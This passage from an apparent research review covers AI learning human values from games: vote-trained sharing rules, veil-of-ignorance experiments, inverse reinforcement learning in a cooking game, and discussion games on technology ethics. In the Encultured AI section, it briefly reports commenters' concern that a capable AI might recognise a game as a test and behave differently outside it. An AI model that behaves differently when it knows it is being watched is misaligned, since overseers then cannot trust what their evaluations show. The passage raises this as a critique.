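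The AI learned from a formula that estimates how likely each player is to vote for a rule based on that player's own payouts, not from votes about justice. An extra coin usually raised this likelihood more for a poorer player than for the rich one. The formula fitted people's behaviour, but it left out any wish to see other players treated fairly.

The AI's policy was a small network that took in 12 numbers (the four endowments, the four contributions and the four fractions) and returned each player's share of the fund. It had no memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers could plot the whole policy and read it. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network 10,000 times, each time using 2,048 simulated votes between its current rule and the liberal egalitarian one, for a total of about 20 million votes. The researchers then tested the result on new people, added the new records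 to the training data and repeated the cycle.

The final rule was close to liberal egalitarian, since it paid players mainly by the fraction of their endowment they contributed. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

### How people voted

| The AI's rule against | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
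| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on rational players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 players recruited | 62.4% |

For the human referees, the preprint by Koster and colleagues has 63.3% instead, from 219 votes.

The vote between the AI's rule and the liberal egalitarian rule was close overall, but it varied with how evenly coins were divided among the players. When all four players had 10 coins, the AI's rule won 64.5% of the votes. In the two most unequal conditions, where a better sharing rule would matter most, it won 47.4% overall, which is not reliably different from an even split. The preprint reports 51.8% for the condition where the poorer players had 4 coins and 43.5% for the one where they had 2.

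The fourth comparison tested whether the recordings of people were needed. Koster and colleagues trained a second AI in the same way, but with simulated players that learned to maximise their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, its rule paid mostly the three poorer players and paid little to the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players. When endowments were equal, the two AI rules did about equally well, so training with imitations of real people helped only when endowments were unequal.

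The 61 human referees were former players who trained for up to an hour, including three full practice games with simulated players, and earned £2 for each vote they won. They responded less to contributions than the AI did and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. Koster and colleagues consider them a strong comparison because they had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing and, unlike the AI, could take earlier rounds into account. But they had to improvise a division each round after little practice. The liberal egalitarian rule, which philosophers had worked out long before, did much better against the AI than the referees did. Most of the AI rule's appeal probably came from this existing idea, with the penalty for low contributors adding a little.

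### What a vote measures

The vote affected players' earnings, so a careless vote could lose them money. Each vote for A added 25 percentage points to the chance that the last four rounds would run under A, so if three of the four players chose it, the chance was 75%. This made the vote incentive-compatible, meaning that players did best for themselves by stating their true preference.

The payment gives players a reason to be honest only about which referee they want for the next four rounds, and an honest answer can be entirely selfish. In the round above, three selfish poor players would vote for the liberal egalitarian rule over the libertarian one because it pays them 7.8 coins instead of 6.4, and a selfish rich player would vote against it. The rule would win by three votes to one even if nobody cared about fairness. Players knew their endowments and knew these would not change, so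 we can't tell from the vote whether they chose a rule because they thought it was just or because it paid them more.

Players' answers to seven questions after the vote help a little in explaining why they voted as they did. Players said which referee would be better for them personally, for everyone and for the majority, and which was fairer, more lenient, more transparent and better at encouraging collaboration. According to the preprint, every answer except the one about leniency predicted how people voted, and the answer about personal gain was by far the strongest predictor. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". The answers about fairness are weak evidence of a separate motive, because players gave them just after voting, when they had a reason to call the referee they had picked fair.

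Asking about fairness first would be better. In *Fairness Views, Equal Sharing, and Contributions in Team Production*, participants answer two questions about fair division before they hear about the game. They then read the rules, rate how fair equal sharing is, and decide how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. If a voting game started this way, an analyst could check how players voted when their stated ideal would cost them money.

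### Majorities and minorities

An AI that maximises votes may favour the majority at the minority's expense. Koster and colleagues raise this objection themselves, calling it the tyranny of the majority. They reply that the problem was less acute in their game because, as in real societies, the disadvantaged outnumbered the advantaged, so the rich player was the minority. For wider use, they suggest building protection for minorities into what the AI maximises, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. In the preprint, they mention constraints that would guarantee fairness or protect particular groups, but they neither recommend nor reject them.

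This reply is reasonable for the game they ran, but it doesn't extend far beyond it. The rich player had two protections that another minority might lack. First, the AI maximised the total number of votes, not the number of groups it won. A fourth vote was worth as much as a third, so the AI could still gain by pleasing the rich player when the other three already supported it. Second, the rich player could stop contributing, which defeated the rule trained on rational players.

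A poor minority would have little to withhold. If three players had 10 coins each and one had 2, the poor player could withhold at most 2 of the group's 32 coins, so a rule that paid that player nothing would cost the others very little. None of the reported votes come from a group like this. The Moral Machine's voting program, which averaged voters' weights, could also override minorities, but its designers could inspect the weights of the people who lost.

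*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by much of the same team, calls training on votes a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. The researchers had already rejected "AI government" in the original paper and presented their method as a way to find policies that human representatives could consider.

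### Choosing before knowing one's own position

People can't favour their own position if they don't know what it will be. Rawls used this idea in his theory of justice, which asks what principles people would choose for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues turned the thought experiment into a game in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). One of the researchers, Gabriel, had earlier proposed using the veil to choose principles for AI.

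The player is in a group of four, each harvesting trees in their own field. The fields are assigned at random, and some have many trees while others have few. The player chooses which of two principles an AI assistant will follow when it helps with the harvest. One is to collect as many trees as possible, which in practice means helping the players with the best fields. The other is to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Half of the participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest learned it only afterwards.

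Across five studies with 2,508 recruits, people behind the veil usually chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew their field. In the second study, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6, which would raise the share making it from 50% to 72%, for example. In the third study, where participants steered a figure around a field and harvested in real time, the veil multiplied the odds by 2.2.

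Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among participants who would now get fewer trees by keeping their principle, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Participants who had chosen the principle of collecting as many trees as possible were no more likely to keep it if they had chosen from behind the veil (29%, compared with 33%). This is better evidence of a value judgement than the investment game offers, because people kept a principle that no longer benefited them. But the second round was hypothetical, so they lost nothing in practice by keeping it.

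Caution could also explain these choices, because someone who might end up in the worst field has a selfish reason to insure against it. To test this, the researchers measured participants' attitudes to risk and recorded whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5%, and political orientation for even less. The comparison somewhat overstates the role of fairness, because people who have just chosen the principle of helping the disadvantaged will naturally describe it as fair, whatever their reason for choosing it.

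When the researchers told participants that the other three players were computer programs, the veil still made participants more likely to choose to help the worst-off, even though no other people stood to benefit. When they labeled the principles only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed charts of the results instead of descriptions, the veil had no significant effect. Wording therefore mattered here, as it did in the dispute over the Moral Machine's missing option. The researchers also offered only two principles, and the other players in every study were programs, even when participants believed they were people. No AI learned from the answers, and the assistant in the real-time version followed prepared routes for whichever principle the participant chose.

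The two designs could be combined by letting investment game players try both referees as before and then vote, knowing that the endowments would be randomly reassigned before the last paid rounds. With the contributions in the worked example, all three rules pay out the same total, so a player equally likely to have any of the four positions would expect about 8 coins under each. A selfish voter who didn't mind risk would then care only about how much each rule gets people to contribute. Voters who cared about fairness would still have a reason to prefer one division over another, but so would voters who wanted to avoid risk.

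### Sharing a resource that can run out

In Democratic AI's game, players got new coins every round regardless of how they had behaved. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, replaced the coins with a shared stock that can run out, like a fishery. The stock starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a manager hands some of it to four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but if the stock falls to zero it never recovers.

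This time the researchers trained the AI manager to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes. They compared it with simple managers that followed this rule:

player's allocation = w × (stock / 4) + (1 − w) × stock × (player's share of the last round's returns)

With w = 1, every player got the same amount. Too many players kept what they were given, and only 5% of games reached the fortieth round with all four still taking part. With w = 0, allocations were proportional to what players returned, so a player who returned nothing got nothing from then on. At least one player lasted to the end in 60% of these games, but all four never did.

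The AI manager produced about 150% more earnings than the proportional manager and spread them more equally. In 65% of its games at least one player lasted to the end, and in more than half of those games all four did. It usually cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It shared more equally when the stock was high.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues turned this last habit into a formula people could understand, w = (stock/200)<sup>22</sup>. When the stock is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190 units w is about 0.32, and at 180 it is about 0.10, so the manager mostly rewards those who returned the most. In a test with new players, this manager matched the AI's earnings with less inequality. A second AI, trained on more data, earned somewhat more than the formula but again divided the money less equally. Players clearly preferred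 the formula, rating it fairer and easier to understand and saying they would rather play under it again.

That result is a warning about choosing what an AI should maximise on people's behalf. The researchers chose earnings, and the AI delivered them, but the players still preferred the formula. However, players under the formula read how the manager would treat them, while players under the AI read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, so the explanation may account for some of the preference.

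Researchers have since studied the problem on networks. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a simulated game in which each member is both a player and a local stock, and an AI learns how to allocate resources between neighbours. The simulation can show which allocations keep a system going, but not whether people would accept them.

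### Repeated votes and their cost

Democratic AI had a weakness in that the researchers chose the rival rules. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a successor, HCMD-zero, that doesn't need chosen rivals. It begins with a manager that divides the fund at random. People play two games, which at first differ only by chance, and vote for the one they preferred. The researchers train imitation players on those records, use them to train a slightly more popular rule, and try that rule on new people. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Repeating the cycle also eases a circular problem, since imitation players learn from people who played under poor rules, but people may behave differently under good ones.

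Repeated training on public votes could also invite manipulation. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will shape a policy may try to sway it. The paid vote in Democratic AI would not prevent this, because it rewards honesty only about the next four rounds. Someone who expected to live under the final policy could have far more at stake than the few coins they could earn in those rounds.

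Ordinary participation has a cost too. Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in an experiment without AI, reported in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*. In the experiment, 76 groups of five played 25 rounds of a game in which contributions to a common fund doubled. In most groups, members voted each round on whether the proceeds should go to those who had contributed at least the average, those who had contributed no more than the average, or everyone equally. They could also abstain.

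| Condition | Average contribution, out of 10 | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| No vote, equal shares | 3.88 | – |
| Free vote | 6.99 | 2.4% |
| Vote costs 1 unit | 6.44 | 26.7% |
| Vote costs 3 units | 5.12 | 40.0% |

When voting was free, people mostly voted to reward contributors, and contributions rose over time. Those who voted this way also contributed the most, so they tended to benefit from their own votes, and self-interest and fairness again favored the same choice. When voting cost 3 units, abstainers earned more on average than active voters in the same group and round. Support for rewarding contributors held up among those who kept voting, so a record of the votes cast would have shown no obvious problem even with two in five missing. A public game that charges no fee still takes its players' time. Asking participants afterwards how they had voted would not have corrected the record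 either, since their answers became less accurate as voting became more expensive.

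## Inferring values from behaviour inside a game

Players of the Moral Machine click on an outcome, and players of the investment game vote for a referee. In both, the researchers decided in advance which actions would count as choices. Most games record many other actions, such as walking around, picking things up, and handing them over or keeping them. Any of these could be evidence of what the player cares about.

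Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the goals or rewards that would explain a person's observed actions, such as their moves in a game. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the method to train AI agents on how willing two groups of Americans were to help a stranger in a cooking game. The study is small, but it covers the whole process from free play to a trained agent.

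### Working backwards from play

The method has three steps:

1. Record the play. At each moment the software stores the state of the game (where everyone and everything is) and the player's action.
2. Describe each state by features, which are numbers that the designers think might matter, such as whether the player is holding an onion.
3. Find a weight for each feature, so that the recorded play would be a sensible way to collect reward.

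The third step has no unique answer. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, points out that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. The usual way to choose among them is called maximum entropy. It assumes that players are as random as they can be while still producing the averages in the record. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the resulting formula, which in words is

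P(play) = e^(R(play)) / (the sum of e^(R) over every possible play)

R(play) = w<sub>1</sub> × f<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> × f<sub>2</sub> + ...

This is the choice model from the first section, where each option is now a "play", meaning a whole sequence of moves. Each f is a feature's total over the play, and each w is that feature's weight.

An invented cooking game has two features, soups delivered and onions given to a neighbour. A player can play a round in only three ways, and the software has recorded 100 rounds.

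| Way of playing | Soups | Onions given | Rounds recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook only | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| Help once | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| Dawdle | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The program starts with both weights at zero, which makes the three ways equally likely and predicts averages of 2.33 soups and 0.33 onions given. The real averages are higher, at 2.5 and 0.4, so the program raises both weights a little and predicts again. It repeats this until the averages match, at weights of 1.61 for a soup and 1.39 for an onion given. A player who only cooks adds one soup to what a dawdler achieves, and e^1.61 is about 5, so the model predicts this choice five times as often as dawdling. Helping adds one onion given, and e^1.39 is about 4, so the model predicts it four times as often. Dawdling achieves less than either and counts as a random mistake in the model.

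The weights also predict how players would behave in kitchens that nobody has played in. If a player could help without losing any soup, the model predicts they would do so 80% of the time. If helping meant losing two soups, the figure would drop to 14%. A program that had only memorised the players' moves could not make these predictions, which is the main reason to estimate rewards.

In a real game nobody can list every possible play, so the program trains a simulated player on the current rewards, records its play, and compares its averages with those of the human players. A neural network can also replace the weighted sum. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the gap between the two sets of averages is then the error signal used to train the network.

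In games with random events, the basic formula treats players as though they were drawn to uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a variant that avoids this by counting only the randomness in the player's own choices. A game about floods or epidemics would need that variant, because its designers might otherwise wrongly conclude that the public likes taking risks with disasters.

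### The onion soup experiment

Oliveira and colleagues used a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial game about running a kitchen. Two chefs work in neighbouring kitchens for 60 seconds. A chef earns 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, fetching a bowl, filling it with soup and delivering it. The chef on the left has onions close by, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left chef can leave an onion for the other on a shared counter called the "cooperation bridge", but this takes time away from making their own soup.

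Each participant played on the left in round 1, on the right in round 2 and on the left again in round 3. The other chef was a program, although participants didn't know this. When the program was on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2 it gave onions to a randomly chosen half of the participants and none to the rest.

The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States through crowdsourcing websites, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to help more. In round 1, the Latino participants did help more, giving away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for the White participants.

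The researchers then cut the round 1 recordings into 2,958 short traces. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in their own pot or on the bridge. In 476 traces (16%), the onion went to the other chef. The software represented each moment as 18 numbers, such as the player's position relative to the stove and whether there was an onion on the bridge, and a small neural network turned these numbers into a reward. Oliveira and colleagues trained four agents this way, one each on the Latino players' traces, the White players' traces, the traces that ended in sharing, and the traces that ended in cooking.

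They compared the agents by a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing an onion / average reward per step when cooking it

A higher ratio means that the agent's reward function favours sharing more. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, and the one trained only on cooking had the lowest. The Latino and White agents were in between, and the Latino agent had the higher ratio of the two, in line with the players themselves.

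The University of Washington, where most of the team worked, announced in a press release that the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions. The paper supports this with a few example runs and with ratios that describe the reward function. It doesn't report how many onions the agents gave away.

### Transfer to new situations

Oliveira and colleagues moved the onion store, counters and starting positions to create six new kitchens. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. Without further training, the Latino agent had a higher sharing ratio than the White agent in all six. Both agents had relatively high ratios where helping took fewer steps, so their learned rewards responded to effort as well as to generosity. This was a fair but mild test of whether those rewards carry over to new situations, since the new kitchens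 kept the chefs, onions and bridge.

The second test used money instead of a kitchen. An agent starts with 5 units and a poorer neighbour with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lose 1 or 2 units to expenses, and the agent decides whether to keep its savings or donate 1 unit. Every six to ten steps, the agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units in pay and the neighbour receives 2. The Latino agent donated more often than the White one, even when the researchers changed the length of the game and the odds of the larger expense.

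The researchers, not the agents, matched onions to money. They did this by hand, turning "onions in pot" into "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource". They gave every agent a reward of 1 for having money. The reward for its neighbour having money depended on the kitchen data and was 0.08 for the White agent and 0.27 for the Latino one. They also added a penalty for running out of money, which didn't come from the players. They then trained new policies on these rewards.

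After that, the result was largely predictable, because an agent that earns more when its neighbour has money will tend to donate more, wherever the number came from. The test shows that a reward can be moved from one task to another if a person decides how the tasks correspond. Finding out whether the number means the same thing in both tasks requires testing people, and Oliveira and colleagues didn't have their participants play the donation game. They suggest doing so, and accept that if people's donations didn't match the agents', the agents would be misaligned with the groups they came from.

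The Latino players shared about 1.7 times as much as the White players, but the reward carried into the donation game was about 3.4 times as large. The two figures needn't match, because the reward function spreads the value of sharing over several features, including whether there is an onion on the bridge. But the researchers carried over only one of these features, so the donation game may well exaggerate the difference between the groups.

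### What an onion measures

Every participant recruited through Prolific, the largest source, received US$2 for about ten minutes. Nobody earned more for delivering soup or for helping, so a player who gave away an onion lost some points but no money. Oliveira and colleagues think the lack of money at stake may have widened the gap between the groups. In the investment game, by contrast, generosity cost players part of their earnings.

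The study also uses one behaviour in one kitchen as a proxy for altruism. Somebody who gives away onions might be generous, or might want to stop a repeated call for help that they find irritating. Someone else might be generous with money but ruthless in games because they regard winning as the point of playing. Oliveira and colleagues mention an experiment in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If framing changes behaviour that much, a reward learned under one framing may not hold under another.

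Playing the game can also change how much people share. The researchers report that participants who received onions in round 2 shared about twice as much in round 3 as in round 1, while those who received none shared about as much as before. This didn't affect the agents, because the researchers trained them only on round 1. A public game would have no such baseline. After a few matches, each player's generosity would partly reflect the partners the software had assigned, and a designer could make a whole population look kinder by adding a few helpful bots.

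The later rounds can still be informative. A person who gives help after receiving it may be acting on a belief in reciprocity, which is arguably a better candidate for a value than a habit of handing out onions. But a reward function could learn this only if its features included the partner's earlier actions. The 18 numbers in this study describe only the present moment, so the reward function couldn't represent reciprocity even if every player valued it.

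### From a group's average to a culture's value

In the press release, the study's senior author, Rajesh Rao, suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. The motive is reasonable, since the alternative is often one set of values for everybody. But a group's average hides large differences among its members. The standard deviation of sharing was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, both more than twice the gap of 0.10 between the group averages. Many White participants must have shared more than many Latino ones. An assistant that guessed a user's generosity from their ethnicity would be stereotyping them even when it guessed correctly, and it would often be wrong.

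The groups also differed by gender, with women making up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group. Men shared more than women in this game. Oliveira and colleagues report that gender had twice the effect of group, although the difference between the groups remained significant. They didn't balance the training data by gender, so some of what the "Latino" agent learned may have come from the larger share of men in its data. Players who moved more onions also had more influence on the traces, because each trip counted once, although playing faster doesn't make someone more representative of their culture.

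Even a perfectly balanced average would describe what people do, which can differ from what they think is right. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learning this way could pick up a group's prejudices, and they propose filters on what it learns and does. Someone would then have to decide which habits count as values and which as prejudices, and they couldn't determine that from the players' behaviour. An average also doesn't amount to shared values in either sense used here, because the players didn't agree on how much to share and nobody asked them to accept a procedure for settling it.

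### Why behaviour alone doesn't fix values

Even with a larger and better balanced sample, no amount of observation would be enough to determine players' values from their actions alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair: a reward function, and a "planner" that turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and many different pairs produce the same ones.

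In the invented kitchen, the record of 50, 40 and 10 rounds fits players who value soups at 1.61 and onions given at 1.39, and who usually choose well. It fits equally well if both weights are negative and the players reliably choose badly, favouring the options they like least. It also fits players who want nothing and play this way out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

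Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, does not identify the right pair. The pair with everything reversed is hardly more complicated than the original, since it takes only two minus signs, and the pairs with empty or trivial goals are among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that any explanation people would find reasonable has to be complicated, because it must include a lot of detail about how human judgement goes wrong.

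Watching people in more situations helps an observer work out what they want only if the observer already knows how they choose. Otherwise, every new situation leaves the same set of rival explanations.

No one designing a values game would conclude that players hate soup, and people read each other's intentions well enough every day. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These beliefs don't come from observation alone. The proof therefore leaves open the possibility of learning values from play, but it shows that part of every estimate comes from the researcher's assumptions, which the researcher should state.

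The plausible alternative explanations matter more in practice. A player who never used the bridge may have been selfish or too slow, or may not have understood that the exclamation mark signalled a call for help. The tutorial required players to move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup, but not to share. The maximum entropy formula, like the basic choice model, allows only for random mistakes. If half the generous players never noticed the bridge, its estimate of how much people care about others would be too low.

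Researchers still disagree about how much such errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so what matters is how much error the method can tolerate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small, maliciously chosen biases in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also identified reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

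A values game probably has a better chance than everyday life of meeting such conditions, since its designer controls the options and can remove some sources of confusion. Skalse and Abate showed earlier that the noisy-choice model leads to the right behaviour in the long run only if people take the best action more often than any other. A designer could check that players do this in easy cases before trusting their choices in hard ones.

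### Extra information that helps

One remedy is to watch people pursue goals that the researcher already knows. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes using such tasks to learn what mistakes a person tends to make, then accounting for those mistakes when inferring the person's unknown goals in other tasks. In the cooking game, the researchers could have asked each participant to spend a practice round giving away as many onions as possible. Giving nothing in the real round would then be much better evidence of indifference from a participant who had done this easily than from one who had never found the bridge.

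In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour paired with its true reward. This removes the need for a model of human error. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards even from very poor demonstrations, about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. However, the behaviour has to be of the same kind in training and in use, and somebody has to supply the true rewards. That is easy when the goal is to reach a point on a table, but nobody can supply the true reward for a player's view of justice. Telling players to act justly would not solve this, because researchers would still not know what the players think justice is.

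Varying the situation also helps, provided the assumptions about how people choose are roughly right. Oliveira and colleagues built six more kitchens but tested only the agents in them. If people had played in them too, the researchers could have seen how quickly sharing fell as it took more effort, and so separated concern for the other chef from reluctance to walk. Similarly, Gleave and Toyer note that many of the reward functions that fit a record of behaviour differ only in situations the record doesn't contain, which may be the ones an AI system later meets.

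The last option is to ask players directly. Gleave and Toyer note that asking the user to make comparisons can avoid this ambiguity, though it takes more mental effort. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines such comparisons with evidence from behaviour. In a game, the software could stop after a round and ask, "You kept all your onions. Was that what you wanted to do?" The answer might be self-serving, and people don't always answer the same moral question consistently, but it would still rule out many explanations that the recording leaves open. Asking would also remove part of the original appeal of games, which was that people wouldn't have to put their values into words.

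### The rescue drone and its three dilemmas

In the rescue-drone game from the first section, Deshmukh and colleagues handled the ambiguity by designing the scenes around set interpretations of the player's choices. They created three kinds of dilemma, each linked to a school of ethics. Utilitarians judge actions by their total benefit, deontologists by rules and duties, and virtue ethicists by the character those actions show.

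| School | The scene | The player decides | Another reading of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Two buildings on fire, one with many people and one with few | Which to save | The player went to the nearer fire |
| Duty-based | A fire in a restricted area, such as an airport or dock | Whether to enter | Entering honours a duty to rescue |
| Virtue-based | People in a dangerous place, such as a fireworks store | Whether to risk the drone | Staying out keeps the drone for other rescues |

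The software uses the player's responses to estimate how closely the player aligns with each school, then shows them the result. Deshmukh and colleagues don't give the scoring formula. Presumably, saving the larger group counts as utilitarian, staying out of the airport as duty-based, and flying into the fireworks store as brave.

The problem is the last column of the table. A utilitarian would often fly into the airport and the fireworks store, so two of the three scenes can't distinguish utilitarianism from rival views without further information. It's also odd to call a player brave for risking a drone. The labels are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. At least anyone can see and dispute them here, while they would be harder to find in a neural network. A better version would combine the scenes, for instance by varying how many people are inside the restricted area.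 If a player stays out for two people but enters for fifty, that would show more about the weight they give to rules than a single yes or no.

Deshmukh and colleagues planned user tests and a comparison with questionnaires, but no results from either seem to have come out. The CCAIS project page offers a playable version and lists two publications, neither of which is a user study.

### Encultured AI's game

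In August 2022 Encultured AI, a company co-founded by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, announced a much more ambitious game. It would be a commercial product where many people could have fun in different ways and developers could test experimental AI systems. If a system ruined the fun, by wrecking things or changing the players' culture in ways they disliked, that would be a reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. The company hoped eventually to challenge leading AI laboratories to play in a way that people would "end up endorsing".

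The plan was to test AI systems, not to collect values for training them. One advantage over the cooking and drone games is that players would react to what an AI system did, and those reactions would need less interpretation than a dropped onion in the cooking game. But a player might enjoy having an AI cheat on their behalf and still think it wrong. Commenters on the announcement also objected that a capable AI might recognise the game as a test and behave differently outside it. Others doubted that the founders understood how hard it is to make a good game.

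The company has since turned to healthcare. It now does business as HealthcareAgents, according to *Andrew Critch*, a Foresight Institute profile. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, a 2024 post, Critch describes a service that gathers patients' medical records, researches their health questions and helps them prepare for appointments. He says he chose healthcare because he wants to strengthen industries that serve humans and not machines. He also lists entertainment among these industries, but he doesn't say in the post what happened to the game.

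## Role-play and discussion games about society's future

In a discussion game, players argue with each other about what to do, so the record includes their reasons, which are usually its most useful part. In the cooking game, the researchers had to infer players' reasons from what they did with their onions. TechEthos, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies, had 331 people in six countries play a discussion game. A later study with only ten players used a language model to turn what they said into moral profiles, then tested the profiles.

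### The Citizen World Council

TechEthos ran from 2021 to 2023 and dealt with climate engineering, neurotechnologies (devices that read or influence the brain) and digital extended reality, which for the project includes both virtual reality and language technology such as chatbots. The project's game opens with the line "You have been chosen to sit on the Citizen World Council" (Alliaj, Mehnert and Söderström, *A serious game to generate societal values towards emerging technologies*). The players then decide together what will be best for the world.

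*Tools to develop and advance scenarios* (Umbrello, Vermaas and colleagues, 2022) describes a card game played in three rounds, called ages. The first age's cards are technologies, the second's are everyday uses, and the third's are social and ethical effects. In each age, the players decide together which cards to keep and which to discard. Their choices use up tokens, so they can't do everything they would like. Discarding a card also removes the cards that depend on it, so a group that gives up a technology loses its later uses too. Choices also move social factors such as inequality up or down a scale, and the players work together to keep these factors from reaching a breaking point.

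The game was one part of a workshop that lasted about four hours, including breaks and a closing survey.

| Step | Minutes | What participants do | What the team keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 30 | Give consent, fill in a survey and hear about the technologies | Survey answers |
| Sticky dots | 10 | Mark posters to show which technologies they know, and which excite or concern them | Photographs and counts |
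| Talk in pairs | 25 | Explain their dots to a partner, then to the room | Notes and shows of hands |
| Game | 45 | Play the three ages at tables of three to seven | Cards removed, cards discussed and reasons |
| Reflection | 15 | Say whether they like the world they have made | Notes |
| Story | 30 | Invent a day in the life of someone in that world | Notes and a photograph of the story sheet |

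During the game, moderators explained the rules, asked players why they were making each choice, and took notes on a prepared template. The script relied on these notes rather than audio recording. In the reflection, moderators asked which issues still on the board the players would have liked to deal with. This was sensible because players who had run out of tokens might have kept a card they disliked.

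### From comments to three values

*Anticipation of societal embedding of new and emerging technologies* (Buchinger, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) reports on 20 workshops in Austria, the Czech Republic, Romania, Serbia, Spain and Sweden, with an average of 16 participants each. Before the workshops, 449 people attended "science cafés", where they could learn about the technologies and sign up for the game.

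In *Evolution of advanced TechEthos scenarios*, Buchinger, Mehnert and colleagues (2023) then sorted the workshop comments into categories of values. They used open coding, a technique from the grounded theory research tradition. The coder reads the comments, creates categories to fit them and revises the categories along the way, rather than starting with a fixed list of values.

The prominent values differed by technology. In *Citizen awareness and attitudes towards emerging technologies*, Sahota (2023) reports that people who discussed neurotechnologies stressed health, safety and responsibility. Those who discussed virtual reality and language technology stressed authentic human connection and responsible use, while those who discussed climate engineering put the health of ecosystems first. In their final report, Buchinger and colleagues group the results under three values: equity, reliability,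 and healthy people and planet.

The participants were described as "conditionally excited". After the workshops, more than 70% were excited about how the technologies might develop, while about half also had concerns. Before the game, 62% of the votes on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth expressed concern, compared with 17% for brain imaging. The surveys before and after the game used different questions, so they can't show whether playing changed anyone's mind.

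The project's top three values depend partly on how the team grouped the comments. In Sahota's summary, published two months before the final report, the third value is responsible use and accountability. In the final report, the third value is healthy people and planet, and accountability is part of reliability. Both groupings are reasonable, but a developer who trained an AI system on the top three values would have a different target under each.

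The cards may also have influenced the result. The designers wrote the third-age cards using the project's ethical analysis, which had identified values such as justice, privacy and responsibility. Players who talked about justice found it worth discussing, but they might not have raised it unprompted.

None of this was meant for training AI, and there is no sign that anyone has used it for that. TechEthos told prospective players that it aimed to produce ethics guidelines for the early design of technologies, and CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists suggestions for such guidelines and policy briefs among the results. The headline values would make poor training material because hardly anyone opposes a value like reliability, but the comments behind them are much more specific.

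### A role-playing game about privacy

In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) wanted to help software designers understand their users' values before building anything. They recruited five women and five men aged 21 to 66, half of whom had taken part in an earlier role-playing study. A researcher acted as game master, narrating the story, playing all the other characters and deciding what followed from the players' choices.

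Players appear as themselves in a story about a scam. An email that seems to come from an official institution offers them a free trip. They follow it to an empty office, where a computer prompts them to log in with their national digital identity before a three-minute countdown ends. The computer then unlocks anyway and displays folders of their personal data. On the way out, a concierge asks for help using the internet safely. If they help him, they get a link to a forum for other victims. Otherwise, they have to search social media. Later, they can trace the sender with illegal software or go to the police. At the end, they discover that the game master sent the emails to draw them into the research.

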